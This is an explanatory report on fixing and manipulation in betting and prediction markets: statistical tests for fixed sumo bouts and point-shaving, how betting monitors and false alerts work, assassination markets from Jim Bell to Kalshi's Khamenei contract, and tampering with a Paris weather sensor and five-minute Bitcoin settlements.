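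The rise in known cases can't settle the argument, because both more fixing and better detection would produce it. The dates in the Clase case are better evidence. According to prosecutors, gamblers had been betting on his pitches with monitored sportsbooks for about two years before the alert about Ortiz, and their biggest listed wins came in the first few weeks. Monitoring helped to convict Clase, but it didn't stop him early or deter him for long. The critics are therefore more convincing on micro-bets, where each bet can be small and the play looks ordinary. The defense of legal betting is stronger for bets like those on Porter, which attract attention when they are large enough to be very profitable. Sportsbooks can also reduce the possible winnings and still keep betting records, as they did after the indictment, when they agreed with baseball to cap bets on single pitches.

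## Detecting fixed events from results and betting patterns

The alert about Ortiz's two pitches gave investigators a reason to search phones and bank records. Without an alert or an informer, outsiders can usually study only the result and the betting. Some statistical tests are designed to detect results that honest competitors would rarely produce. Others are designed to detect odds or bets that are hard to explain unless somebody knew what was going to happen.

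### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

Top sumo wrestlers fight 15 bouts in a tournament. Those who win at least eight rise in the rankings, and the rest fall. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, calculated that a typical win raised a wrestler about 3 places but the eighth raised him about 11, and that each place was worth roughly $3,000 a year. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins therefore has about $33,000 a year at stake, while an opponent with eight has only about $9,000. Both can gain if the opponent loses on purpose in exchange for something, even if nobody bets on the bout.

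The two economists examined more than 32,000 bouts from 1989 to 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6 percent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and another 19.6 percent with eight. In fact, 12.2 percent finished with seven and 26.0 percent with eight.

On the last day, wrestlers who needed a win to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points the day before and 11 points the day before that, and it was undetectable on day 11. If the wrestlers would have won half of these bouts honestly, each thrown bout raised their chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, so an excess of 25 points would mean that opponents threw about half of these bouts on the last day.

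A wrestler who badly needs a win may try harder, so Duggan and Levitt also checked what happened when the same two men next met. Wrestlers who had won the critical bout were about 8 percentage points less likely than usual to win the next meeting, and their results returned to normal in the one after that. Those who had lost the critical bout showed no such dip. Extra effort in the critical bout would not explain the later losses, which look like repayment. The losses repaid only part of the favor, so they suspected that cash had also changed hands.

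The excess wins also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize, and in three tournaments held while the media were covering allegations of rigging. Three tournaments are weak evidence by themselves. But in 2011 Japanese police found text messages in which wrestlers arranged the results of bouts, and the wrestlers punished afterward tended to be those whose results had looked most suspicious.

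### College favorites that just miss the spread

In 2006 the economist Justin Wolfers published a similar test for point-shaving, based on 44,120 college basketball games from 1989 to 2005. A player on a strong favorite can take a bribe to keep the margin below the spread and still win the game. Wolfers reasoned that a team favored by 14 points should win by 1 to 13 points about as often as by 15 to 27. Too many of the narrower wins would suggest that players were holding back.

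*Is Point Shaving in College Basketball Widespread?* (Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar, 2016) reports Wolfers's figures for teams favored by 12 points or more. These teams won without covering the spread in 46.2 percent of games, and covered it while winning by no more than twice the spread in 40.7 percent. Moving about 3 percent of games from the first group to the second would make the two equal. Wolfers assumed that about half of the bribed teams would have missed the spread anyway, so he doubled the figure and estimated that 6 percent of strong favorites shaved points. According to *A case study in sports law analytics*, his estimate across all games was about 1 percent, or roughly 500 games.

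The estimate assumes that margins in honest games are symmetric around the spread. In KSUT's *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006), an interviewer suggested that big favorites might just let down their guard, and Wolfers replied that this was "absolutely a possibility".

Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, looked for the same pattern in games that gamblers were unlikely to have fixed. Gamblers who have bribed a favorite will bet on the underdog, which tends to narrow the spread before the game. The economists therefore compared 4,350 games in which the spread had widened with 4,956 in which it had narrowed or stayed the same, according to the University of Illinois' *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving*. The pattern was very similar in both groups. They also found it in games between minor teams for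 which Las Vegas offered no spread, using published ratings of team strength to estimate one.

Their innocent explanation is that a team with a small lead near the end holds on to the ball to use up time, which helps it win but also keeps the margin small. A team that is far ahead has no need to stall, so its lead can keep growing.

In *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments*, Gregory (2018) tested this idea with a model of how teams choose their shots. He used first-half play from 5,258 games to estimate the abilities of favorites and underdogs, then simulated second halves in which both teams cared only about winning. Although the model contained no bribes, applying Wolfers's test to the simulated games produced a point-shaving rate statistically indistinguishable from Wolfers's estimate.

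Berkowitz and his co-authors avoided the symmetry assumption by using bets on who would win. In 21,190 games from 2007 to 2013, strong favorites won without covering the spread 44.8 percent of the time and won by between one and two times the spread 39.3 percent of the time. This 5.5-point gap is almost exactly what Wolfers had found. The odds implied that these teams would win 91.7 percent of their games. If half of them cover the spread, about 41.7 percent should win without covering it, which accounts for 2.4 points of the gap. Most of the rest arises because the favorites actually won 94.3 percent of their games, which point shaving can't explain because it doesn't make a team win more often.

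Borghesi, in *Widespread corruption in sports gambling*, also found the pattern in professional basketball and American football, and argued that well-paid players had too much to lose by cheating. Clase's conviction weakens that argument. Still, fixing would have to be very common among professionals to produce the pattern in two whole leagues.

*Failing to Cover* (Diemer and Leeds, 2013) reported results consistent with point-shaving in the regular season but not in the national college tournament, where players have more reason to win and more people are watching. This fits the innocent explanation less well, because leading teams presumably stall in the tournament too. But the tournament has fewer than 70 games a year, and only some involve strong favorites, so the pattern may be harder to detect there.

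The critics have the stronger argument. Duggan and Levitt also predicted repayment in the next bout, which extra effort couldn't explain, but Wolfers had only the lopsided margins, which ordinary tactics also produce.

That makes Wolfers's test unreliable, but it doesn't show that fixing is rare. In October 2025 the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2025), where Heston teaches, repeated his and Bernhardt's conclusion that the evidence doesn't support claims of widespread corruption. Less than three months later, prosecutors announced the college basketball charges. The fixers in that case mostly chose underdogs. Wolfers's test counts only games that strong favorites win, so even a sound version would have missed most of the alleged fixes.

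### How betting monitors work

A monitoring company first estimates what the odds should be. Before a match, its model uses past results, injuries and what each team has at stake. Once play begins, the model adjusts for the score and the time left.

Suppose two soccer teams would normally score 2.7 goals between them in 90 minutes, at a steady rate. With ten minutes left, they should score another 0.3 on average, and the chance of at least one more goal is

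1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26 percent.

Fair odds would return about $3.86 for every dollar bet on another goal. If bookmakers offer only $2, their odds imply an even chance of one.

The software compares expected odds with the odds offered by many bookmakers and sends an alert when the gap is unusually large. It can also use the amounts bet, where bookmakers share them, because a $200,000 bet on a fourth-division match is strange even if the odds barely move.

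A human analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. The best striker may have dropped out an hour before the match, or one bookmaker may have posted the wrong odds and others copied them. The analyst also considers which bets attracted the money and whether the play looked suspicious. If no innocent explanation seems adequate, the analyst reports the match as suspicious.

The amount of money bet matters more for detecting a fix than the number of bets. The economists Paul and Weinbach found no unusual share of bets against big college favorites in 2011, which they took as evidence against widespread point-shaving. As *A case study in sports law analytics* notes, Diemer objected that they had counted bets and not dollars. Fixers try to tell few people, so a fix is more likely to show up as one or two large bets than as many small ones.

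Machine learning can improve estimates of what the odds should be, or pick out matches that resemble earlier fixes. But training software to recognize fixes requires examples, and courts have confirmed relatively few. Fixes that nobody noticed go into the training data as clean matches, so the software may detect only the kinds of fix that people already catch.

In 2026, Dai and colleagues used Polymarket's public blockchain records to identify likely manipulators of Bitcoin contracts. An account that wins improbably often also stands out in such records. If prices are accurate and an account buys 20 unrelated contracts at $0.10 each, about two should pay out, and the chance that ten or more do is about 7 in a million.

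### The Skënderbeu ruling

In 2018 UEFA, the governing body of European soccer, banned the Albanian club Skënderbeu from its competitions for ten years and fined it €1 million for match-fixing. UEFA's Betting Fraud Detection System had flagged more than 50 of the club's matches. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, the main court for international sports disputes, dismissed Skënderbeu's appeal in July 2019.

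The CAS panel found "to its comfortable satisfaction" that the club was responsible. This standard is common in sports cases. It is stricter than a balance of probabilities but looser than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so statistical evidence is much more useful to a sports body than to a criminal prosecutor.

An earlier CAS panel considered the system's reports in 2016, when Skënderbeu challenged a one-season ban. The panel upheld the ban but distinguished the betting figures from the analysts' interpretation of them. It regarded unusual odds as valuable evidence, but wanted other supporting facts before treating the odds as a sign of match-fixing.

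In a separate case, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) overturned penalties from the Albanian soccer association because the association's rules gave them no proper legal basis. CAS stressed that it had not found the evidence unreliable. It called the betting reports a "valuable tool", although it did not need to examine them in detail.

According to UEFA, Switzerland's Federal Tribunal later rejected the club's appeal against the ten-year ban and confirmed that the monitoring system is credible and reliable. However, Swiss judges review sports arbitration on narrow grounds and generally leave the weighing of evidence to the arbitrators, so the ruling is a weaker endorsement of the system than UEFA suggests.

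### Why many alerts are false

The 2016 panel had a good statistical reason to want more than unusual odds. Suppose fixers rig 1 percent of 10,000 matches. A test that catches 90 percent of fixed matches and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

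Of the 189 flagged matches, 90, or 48 percent, are fixed. If fixers rig 0.1 percent of matches, the same test flags about 109 matches, of which 9 are fixed.

Further evidence can make detection much more accurate. Suppose an analyst reviews the 189 matches the software flagged and confirms 90 percent of the fixed ones and 5 percent of the clean ones. That leaves 81 fixed matches and about 5 clean ones, so 94 percent of those are fixed. But the analyst needs information that the software didn't use, because someone who looks only at the same odds will tend to repeat the software's mistakes.

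Sportradar's final list contains only 1 in 709 of the matches it monitors, so its software and analysts together can't be wrongly flagging close to 1 percent of clean matches. But wrongly flagging even 0.07 percent of about 790,000 matches would produce roughly 550 false reports, half of its total for 2025. The true rate is unknown because nobody has a reliable list of clean matches.

Repeated alerts about one club are stronger evidence than a single alert. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, a club that plays 50 matches a season would set off one false alarm every two years on average, so the more than 50 alerts about Skënderbeu are very unlikely to be due to chance. They could still share an innocent cause, such as a model that is consistently wrong about the club.

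The same problem affects searches of blockchain records. If a million accounts each bought 20 contracts like those in the earlier example, about seven of the accounts would have ten or more winners by luck alone.

### Fixes that the tests miss

Betting monitors can detect a fix only if enough money is bet on the event to move the odds or make a bet stand out. Many of the bets on Clase's pitches were small, which may help explain why the scheme lasted so long.

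Tests of results can work without betting data, as in the sumo study, but they need many similar events and a clear idea of who gains from which result. A single boxing match offers too little data. Clase threw enough pitches for a statistical test, but one extra miss in a game would hardly affect his record, so investigators needed the betting records to know which misses to examine.

Informed betting is even harder to distinguish from fixing. If a team's physiotherapist learns that the goalkeeper is injured and bets against the team, the odds may move just as they would if someone had bribed the goalkeeper. The team may later explain the movement by announcing the injury, but some private information never becomes public. The bets on Clase's fast pitch of May 19, 2023 would have looked the same whether the pitch was fixed or the bettors had only received a tip about it. An unusual bet can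 show that someone probably knew the outcome in advance, but investigators usually need messages, payments or testimony to establish that anyone changed the outcome.

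## Assassination markets, from the 1990s proposal to the Khamenei contract

An assassination market offers a prize for predicting the date a named person will die. The person best placed to predict that date is someone who plans to kill them, so the prize works as a bounty. The market is designed to attract the kind of suspiciously accurate bet that a bookmaker would treat as a warning sign.

The engineer Timothy May wrote about such markets in 1994 for the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers and activists who hoped cryptography would weaken governments. Jim Bell, a libertarian and MIT graduate who also posted to the list, made the idea notorious with *Assassination Politics*, an essay he first circulated in 1995 and 1996. In it, Bell (1997) argued that ordinary people could use such a market to get rid of officials they hated, and eventually of government itself.

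### Bell's argument

Bell imagined an organization that published a list of names, each with the sum donors had contributed. Anyone who correctly predicted the date of a death would collect the money. Guessers would have to pay to enter, which would discourage people with no particular reason to expect a death on the day they chose.

Suppose the prize is $100,000 and the target has a 1 percent chance of dying in the coming year. A stranger who picks a day at random has about a 1 in 36,500 chance of being right, so the guess is worth about $2.74. If entry costs $100, the stranger has no financial reason to enter. For someone who is sure they can cause the death on a chosen day, the same guess is worth the full $100,000.

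Many small donations could fund the prize. Bell calculated that if one American in a thousand gave $1 toward an official's death, the bounty would be $250,000. Donors could claim that they had only paid for a prediction, which would make them harder to prosecute than someone who hires a killer.

Bell defended this as a libertarian response to people who used force or fraud against others, a group in which he included tax collectors. But the market would include no check on whether a target had done anything wrong. It would also pay for the death of a judge or a former spouse if somebody put up the money. The essay disgusted some anarchists on the mailing list because they objected to governments for using violence, and Bell was inviting everyone to use it too.

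The scheme needs anonymous payments, a prize that the killer can count on receiving, and enough donors who want the target dead.

Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, came close to the anonymous digital cash Bell had in mind, but it keeps a public record of every payment. Winners who want ordinary money also usually have to exchange their bitcoin through a business that checks customers' identities. Even perfect anonymity would hide only the payment, and the murder would still leave witnesses, phone records and physical evidence. A published bounty also warns the target and the police, unlike a private arrangement with a killer.

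The killer's chance of getting paid looks even worse. Nobody can sue an anonymous organization for a murder fee, so whoever holds the money can keep it. Besa Mafia, a website that advertised hired killers in the 2010s, took its customers' bitcoin but carried out no killings. An organization that had paid several winners might keep paying to protect its reputation, but the first killer would have no such record to rely on.

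Besa Mafia's customers sent money, so some people will pay for a death, but most of them had a personal reason. Bell needed thousands of people to pay for the death of an official they had never met. Each $1 gift would be only 1/250,000 of his example bounty, and someone who wanted the official dead would benefit just as much without giving. Political campaigns have the same problem and still raise plenty of money, but their donors don't risk a murder charge.

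Bell never built the market. Federal agents raided his home in April 1997, and prosecutors cited the essay as evidence that he planned to overthrow the government. He pleaded guilty that year to obstructing tax officials and using false Social Security numbers.

### The Pentagon's market

DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, by contrast, was meant to give the Pentagon better forecasts of political developments in the Middle East. Net Exchange, a research firm in San Diego, and the economist Robin Hanson designed the market for about 10,000 users.

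On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan drew attention to sample screens on the project's website. The small print listed Arafat's assassination, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of Jordan's king as possible subjects for contracts. Wyden called the project "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon canceled it within a day, and John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible for it, resigned soon afterward.

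Hanson replied that the stakes were too small to pay for an attack, and Shah and Steinhardt's estimate of $300 in possible winnings supports him. An attacker who bought contracts would also have pushed up the price, which might have given the Pentagon some warning.

Hanson's reply is convincing for the market as planned, but less convincing for what it might have become if it had succeeded. Small stakes give informed people little reason to trade, and the Pentagon would have been tempted to raise them if it found the forecasts useful. By early March 2026, traders had bet more than $115 million on a contract about Iran's leader run by the private company Polymarket, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026).

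### The 2013 site and Augur

In 2013 a self-described crypto-anarchist opened a website called Assassination Market, which collected bitcoin bounties much as Bell had proposed. Its targets included President Barack Obama, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and former Swedish justice minister Beatrice Ask. The largest bounty, on Bernanke, was about 124 bitcoins, then worth roughly $75,000, which was very little given the difficulty of killing a well-guarded official and the probable life in prison.

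All three were still alive in November 2026. By 2015 the site appeared to be defunct, and in 2018 somebody cashed out the bitcoins, which shows how easily the money can go to someone who killed nobody. For most of that year, 124 bitcoins were worth more than $700,000, so the bounty on Bernanke had grown about tenfold without new donations. His survival is weak evidence that large bounties don't work, because few people could still have expected the site to pay.

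Augur, a betting platform that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in July 2018, partly solved that problem. Software held the stakes, and people who owned Augur's tokens reported the results. Within weeks, users had created contracts on whether Donald Trump, Jeff Bezos, Warren Buffett and the actress Betty White would die before the end of the year. Hardly anyone bet on these contracts, and all four people survived the year.

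Unlike Bell's scheme, the Augur contracts had no donors. A killer would have had to win the money from traders who bet on the target's survival, and those traders could stop selling, or ask for a much higher price, once they suspected a plot. In Bell's scheme, donors have already funded the bounty, and a killer doesn't reduce it by buying a guess.

Nobody has publicly tied a killing to any of these markets. Participants would have tried to hide such a link, but the small sums and doubtful payouts make one unlikely.

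People have tried to kill to profit from other financial contracts. Murder for life insurance has a long history. In April 2017, a man bombed the team bus of the German soccer club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would gain value if its shares fell. The bombs injured a player and a police officer, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for attempted murder. He used an ordinary financial market, so he didn't need donors and was certain to be paid if the shares fell.

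Like match-fixers, killers would struggle to find a target that is both easy to reach and heavily bet on. Heads of state attract the most betting but have the best protection, while almost nobody would take the other side of a large bet on a private citizen's death.

### The Khamenei contracts

In January 2026 Kalshi opened contracts on whether Ali Khamenei, the 85-year-old Supreme Leader of Iran, would be "out" by various dates. In a summary on the market's page, Kalshi said a contract would pay if he left office before its deadline. The full terms made an exception for death. If he left "solely because" he had died, Kalshi would settle the contracts at the last traded price before the death, or have a committee choose a fair value if that price seemed wrong.

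Polymarket's international site, which the CFTC doesn't regulate, offered a similar contract with no such exception. US law lets the CFTC block contracts involving assassination, war or terrorism, but American exchanges did not all treat a leader's death the same way. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that Gemini and PredictIt both counted death as leaving office.

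American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began shortly after 1 a.m. Eastern time on February 28 and killed Khamenei. Unconfirmed reports of his death circulated all morning while Kalshi kept its market on his removal open and featured it on its front page. O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem For Its Wall Street Ambitions*, reports that Kalshi also advertised on social media that the odds had reached 68 percent.

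During the day Kalshi announced that it would use the last price before "confirmed reports" of the death. Rumors had already driven up the price, so using it would have paid people largely because he had died. One well-known trader complained that Kalshi had created "an actual death market". Kalshi then called its announcement grammatically ambiguous and went back to the price before the death. It eventually used the price from just before the first strike, at 1:14 a.m.

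The contracts for the March 1 deadline had been trading at about 2 cents, and those for April 1 settled at 29 cents. Kalshi refunded all fees and reimbursed people who had bought at higher prices after the strikes began. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said this cost the company $2.2 million and that no trader lost money.

Risch and Gliksman's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) puts trading on Kalshi at about $54 million across all deadlines. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* gives a similar total, with just over $30 million before February 28 and about $20 million that day. Breen's lower figure of $21.7 million may cover only one deadline.

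Polymarket's contract also required a consensus of credible reporting that Khamenei was out by February 28, and traders disputed whether the reports had come in time. Bloomberg Law reported that payouts were still on hold on March 3. The next day, Chepkova (2026) wrote in *'Khamenei Out' Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* that Polymarket had settled the contract as "yes".

None of this suggests that a bet caused the killing, which required the armed forces of two countries. Insider trading is a more plausible concern. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found six Polymarket accounts that had made a combined $1 million or so by betting that the United States would strike Iran by February 28. All six were opened in February and had bet only on the timing of strikes, and some of the purchases were made hours before the first explosions. Someone with influence over the date could have won such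 a bet by moving an attack a day earlier, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

### The lawsuits over the death clause

Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman sued Kalshi on March 5 on behalf of its customers. They allege that Kalshi hid the clause in fine print, and argue that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office, especially with an American fleet gathering nearby. Mansour had defended the market on social media in the days before the suit, saying that the clause had been in the published rules from the start and that even autocrats sometimes give up power alive.

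Itay Golan filed a second suit on March 24. Golan's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) says that he held 1,436 "yes" contracts for the April deadline, bought for about $575 before fees. He expected $1,436 and received $416.44. He also accuses Kalshi of contradicting itself by telling him that his contracts had settled at 29 cents and that the price at 1:14 a.m. was 2 cents. The lower price was most likely for the March 1 deadline.

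The exception was in the contract's terms, which is a good answer to the claim that Kalshi invented it afterward. Kalshi's promotion of the market on February 28 is harder to defend, because people would see a question about whether Khamenei was "out" while news sites were reporting that he might be dead.

Neither case has produced a reported ruling on the clause. On November 25, 2026, DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker* listed both as pending in federal court in New York, though DeFi Rate had last checked their dockets in August.

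### Whether the clause removes the incentive to kill

Someone who paid $200 for 10,000 of Kalshi's March 1 contracts at 2 cents, just before the strikes, would have received very different amounts under different settlement rules:

| Settlement price | Payout | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents, the price before the first strike | $200 | $0 |
| 68 cents, the odds Kalshi advertised during the rumors | $6,800 | $6,600 |
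| $1, with no death clause | $10,000 | $9,800 |

The clause removes nearly all the profit if the settlement price is taken from trading before anyone expects the attack. If the price has already risen before the settlement price is taken, early buyers still profit from the death.

Whether the price rises depends on how well traders understand the clause. Let q be the chance that a leader leaves office alive before the deadline and d the chance that he dies in office first. Traders who know that death will settle the contract at its current price, p, should value it at

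p = q + d × p, which gives p = q / (1 − d).

The price should equal the chance that the leader leaves office, assuming that he doesn't die. If he has a 5 percent chance of leaving alive and a 20 percent chance of dying, the price should be 6.25 cents. Suppose a plot then raises the chance of death to 60 percent and reduces the chance that he leaves alive to 2.5 percent. The price should still be 6.25 cents. But traders who think that death counts as "yes" would raise the price from 25 cents to 62.5 cents, and a plotter who had bought early could make a large profit.

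Prices on the eve of the strikes suggest that many traders had misunderstood the clause or ignored it. A contract that doesn't pay in full on death should cost less than one that does. Yet *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* reports a higher price on Kalshi (2 cents) than on Polymarket (1 cent) for the same deadline. These prices are too small and too roughly timed to prove much, but 29 cents for the April deadline also seems very high for the chance that Khamenei would leave office alive within about a month. O'Boyle likewise thinks that Kalshi's prices already reflected the risk of his death.

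Even traders who understand the clause may buy if they expect others to push up the price before a death. If they sell while the target is still alive, the clause doesn't affect them. Spreading a frightening rumor might then be as profitable as murder, and much safer. If a killer holds too many contracts to sell without driving down the price, the clause gives them an advantage over someone who only spreads rumors, because a death settles all the contracts at once.

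Prices don't seem to have risen much in the ten days before the strikes. Risch bought April contracts at 28 cents on February 18, and they had gained only a cent by the time of the strikes. The March 1 contracts he bought the same day at 10 cents fell to about 2 cents as the deadline approached. The clause therefore left almost no profit for anyone who bought then, although this evidence comes from only two purchases, and someone who bought in January might have done better.

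On March 2 Kalshi told the CFTC that it was extending the clause to every contract about a person. The new rule lets Kalshi stop trading when it reasonably believes a death is imminent. Particle.news' *Kalshi Sets Pre-Death Payout Rule After Khamenei Bet Dispute* adds that Kalshi can use the price from when people could reasonably have anticipated the death. This should prevent most profits from a last-minute rise, but somebody has to decide when the danger began, which would have been difficult in Khamenei's case because traders had been watching the military buildup for some time. According to Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*, traders can't appeal Kalshi's decision.

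The clause also makes the contract less useful to honest traders. A company that would lose money if Khamenei's death disrupted oil supplies couldn't use the contract to insure against that loss. The clause applies only on Kalshi, so someone who knew the strikes were coming could have bought Polymarket's contract for about a cent and collected a dollar when it settled as "yes".

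## Contracts settled on a measurement: Paris temperatures and five-minute Bitcoin prices

Many event contracts depend on a single source, such as a thermometer or the price of an asset at a particular second. Manipulating the settlement can then be easy, because a trader only has to change the recorded number. No trader could have settled the question of whether Khamenei was dead by tampering with one source, because reporters around the world were trying to confirm it.

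### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

In early April 2026, Polymarket settled its daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris using a weather station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station's readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Both times, the jump produced the highest reading of the day.

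On April 15 the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall. The reading then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. One trader had bet $119 that the temperature would go above 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

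By these figures, the trader held about 21,500 contracts, bought for a little over half a cent each. The price was low because almost everyone thought 18°C would be the day's high. The traders on the other side had together risked $21,398 to win $119, a bet that is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a surprise, including tampering, is below about 1 in 180.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) describes the winning bet as one on a high of 22°C, while Insurance Journal and Michigan Public describe it as a bet against 18°C. A bet against 18°C would have been much easier to rig, because any large enough rise would win it, whereas winning a bet on exactly 22°C would require heating the sensor by the right amount.

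Reports of the April 6 winnings also conflict. The Connexion's *Are French weather forecasts being manipulated as part of a betting scam?* puts winnings at up to $14,000 on the first occasion and $20,000 on the second. Euronews (2026) reports that one user made almost €30,000 on April 6 by betting on a reading above 21°C when most people expected 18°C. The €30,000 may be the total for both days, which Newswav puts at $34,000.

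### What investigators have found

Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France meteorologist, was among those who reported the strange readings. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets a stated condition, so he was already watching the airport station closely. He said the April 15 data had been manipulated.

Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area recorded the jump, so a natural burst of warm air is unlikely. It also found that the winning bet was 20 times larger than the trader's typical bet. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

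Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data system. In a statement to DL News, the agency cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and the sensor data, but did not describe the findings.

The evidence that somebody interfered with the sensor is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence about who did it is weak. Every contract has a holder on each side, so any sudden jump would have made money for somebody. The winning bet was suspiciously large, and so was the total of roughly $1.4 million that traders bet on the two days' contracts. Each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month. But the winning trader could have heated the sensor, heard from somebody who planned to, or just been lucky.

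The hairdryer and lighter mentioned in many reports were guesses by people on weather and betting forums. The airport police and court officials declined to answer questions in April. By early December 2026, no arrest or official finding had become public.

If someone did heat the sensor, the equipment was probably very cheap, so their main risk was getting caught. The tampering could have done far greater harm to other people. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for takeoffs and landings, and Hallali warned that wrong readings could be dangerous.

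Polymarket switched to a station at Paris–Le Bourget airport on April 19. It no longer relied on a suspect sensor, but its contracts still depended on a single station. In July, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. According to the ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), it did so because the site promoted illegal gambling, and it had been concerned about the site since November 2024, long before the temperature spikes.

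When a contract settles on news reports, traders have a similar reason to influence the reporter. An Israeli journalist claimed that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem, according to Insurance Journal. A reporter can at least refuse and make the pressure public, as this one did.

### A Bitcoin contract that lasts five minutes

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. Dai and colleagues studied trading in these contracts and concluded that some traders were buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds of a period to make their bets win.

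The settlement price comes from Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to blockchain software. A large purchase on Binance, the biggest exchange, can move Chainlink's price even though it combines prices from many exchanges. Other traders quickly buy Bitcoin wherever it is cheap and sell it wherever it is expensive, which keeps the exchanges' prices very close together. Binance's price was typically within about 0.025 percent of Chainlink's.

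In a typical five-minute cycle, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Bitcoin's price typically moved by 0.066 percent over the five minutes, or $66 if a bitcoin costs $100,000. A manipulator doesn't need to outweigh all the Bitcoin trading, because only the last price counts. When the price is close to where it started, a push much smaller than $66 can decide the bet.

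Suppose a trader pays $1,000 for 10,000 contracts at $0.10 each on the side that is losing. If that side has a 1 percent chance of winning, the contracts are worth $100 on average. If the trader raises the chance to 34 percent by moving the Bitcoin price late in the five minutes, they are worth $3,400. To do this, the trader might have to buy $1 million of Bitcoin and then sell it at a loss of 0.1 percent, or $1,000. The trader would still make an average profit of $1,400.

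An upward push also raises the starting price of the next five-minute contract. Someone who expects Bitcoin to fall back could bet on "down" in that contract for a second chance to profit.

### The last ten seconds

Dai and colleagues compared Bitcoin trading on Binance in three periods. The first, from July 1 to October 8, 2025, came before Polymarket launched any contracts of this type. In the second, from October 9, 2025, to February 11, 2026, Polymarket offered fifteen-minute and four-hour versions. In the third, from February 12 to April 8, 2026, it also offered the five-minute contract.

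Order flow is the difference between the amounts that traders actively buy and sell. After the five-minute contract launched, order flow in the last ten seconds of each cycle rose by about 50 percent compared with the first period, after allowing for trading earlier in the cycle. Bitcoin's price also moved about 15 percent more in those seconds.

The extra trading was heaviest when it could make the most difference. In about 6 percent of cycles, the contract's price was between $0.40 and $0.60 ten seconds before the close. Order flow rose 3.9 times as much at the end of these cycles as at the end of the others.

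Within ten seconds of settlement, Bitcoin's price also reversed about a tenth of its last-second movement in most cycles and about a quarter in near-even ones. This reversal did not occur before the contract launched. If the late buyers had been reacting to real news about Bitcoin, the price should not have reversed.

To study the effect on bets, Dai and colleagues divided the order flow in the last ten seconds of each cycle by the typical ten-second order flow earlier in that cycle. They labeled the tenth of cycles with the highest ratios "manipulated". These 1,613 cycles had ratios of at least 16. The label doesn't depend on the contract's price or on who won.

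A side that traders gave at least a 90 percent chance ten seconds before the close lost 1 percent of the time in normal cycles and 34 percent of the time when a burst of trading ran against it. In near-even cycles, the side that was slightly behind won 41 percent of the time normally and 65 percent of the time with a burst in its favor.

These figures show how much a large late order can move the price, but it would do so whatever the trader's motive. Among the 604 manipulated cycles with a near-certain favorite, 304 bursts ran against the favorite and 300 supported it. A manipulator has little reason to pay to help a side that is already almost sure to win, except to guard against a push the other way. Some of the bursts were therefore probably ordinary Bitcoin trades that happened to come at the end of a cycle.

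The method also tends to pick quiet cycles, because a burst looks larger when there is little other trading. That may partly explain why 44 percent of the manipulated cycles fell on weekends, against 27 percent of normal ones. But quiet times would also suit a manipulator, since the same amount of money moves the price further.

### Why ordinary bettors lose

Dai and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the two markets. It explains how manipulators can hurt other bettors even in cycles when nobody is manipulating the price.

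In the simplest version, one order arrives on the Bitcoin market and a second follows just before settlement. Some orders come from people who know whether Bitcoin is really worth more or less, and the rest are random. Dealers can't tell the two apart, so they raise their price after any purchase and lower it after any sale. A manipulator who has bet on "up" never pushes the price if the first order was a purchase, because the bet is already winning. After a sale, the manipulator may buy Bitcoin to bring the price back up.

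In the paper's worked example, 30 percent of ordinary Bitcoin orders come from informed traders, and a contract on "up" costs $0.50. Without manipulators, a sale followed by a purchase returns Bitcoin to its starting price, and the contract has an even chance of paying out. This sequence occurs about 23 percent of the time.

When manipulators are around, dealers know that the late purchase may be a push and not a sign that Bitcoin is worth more. They therefore raise the price by less, leaving it slightly below where it started. The contract's chance of paying after this sequence falls from 50 percent to about 37 percent, while the other sequences are unaffected. The contract's average value falls by

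0.23 × (0.50 − 0.37) ≈ $0.03.

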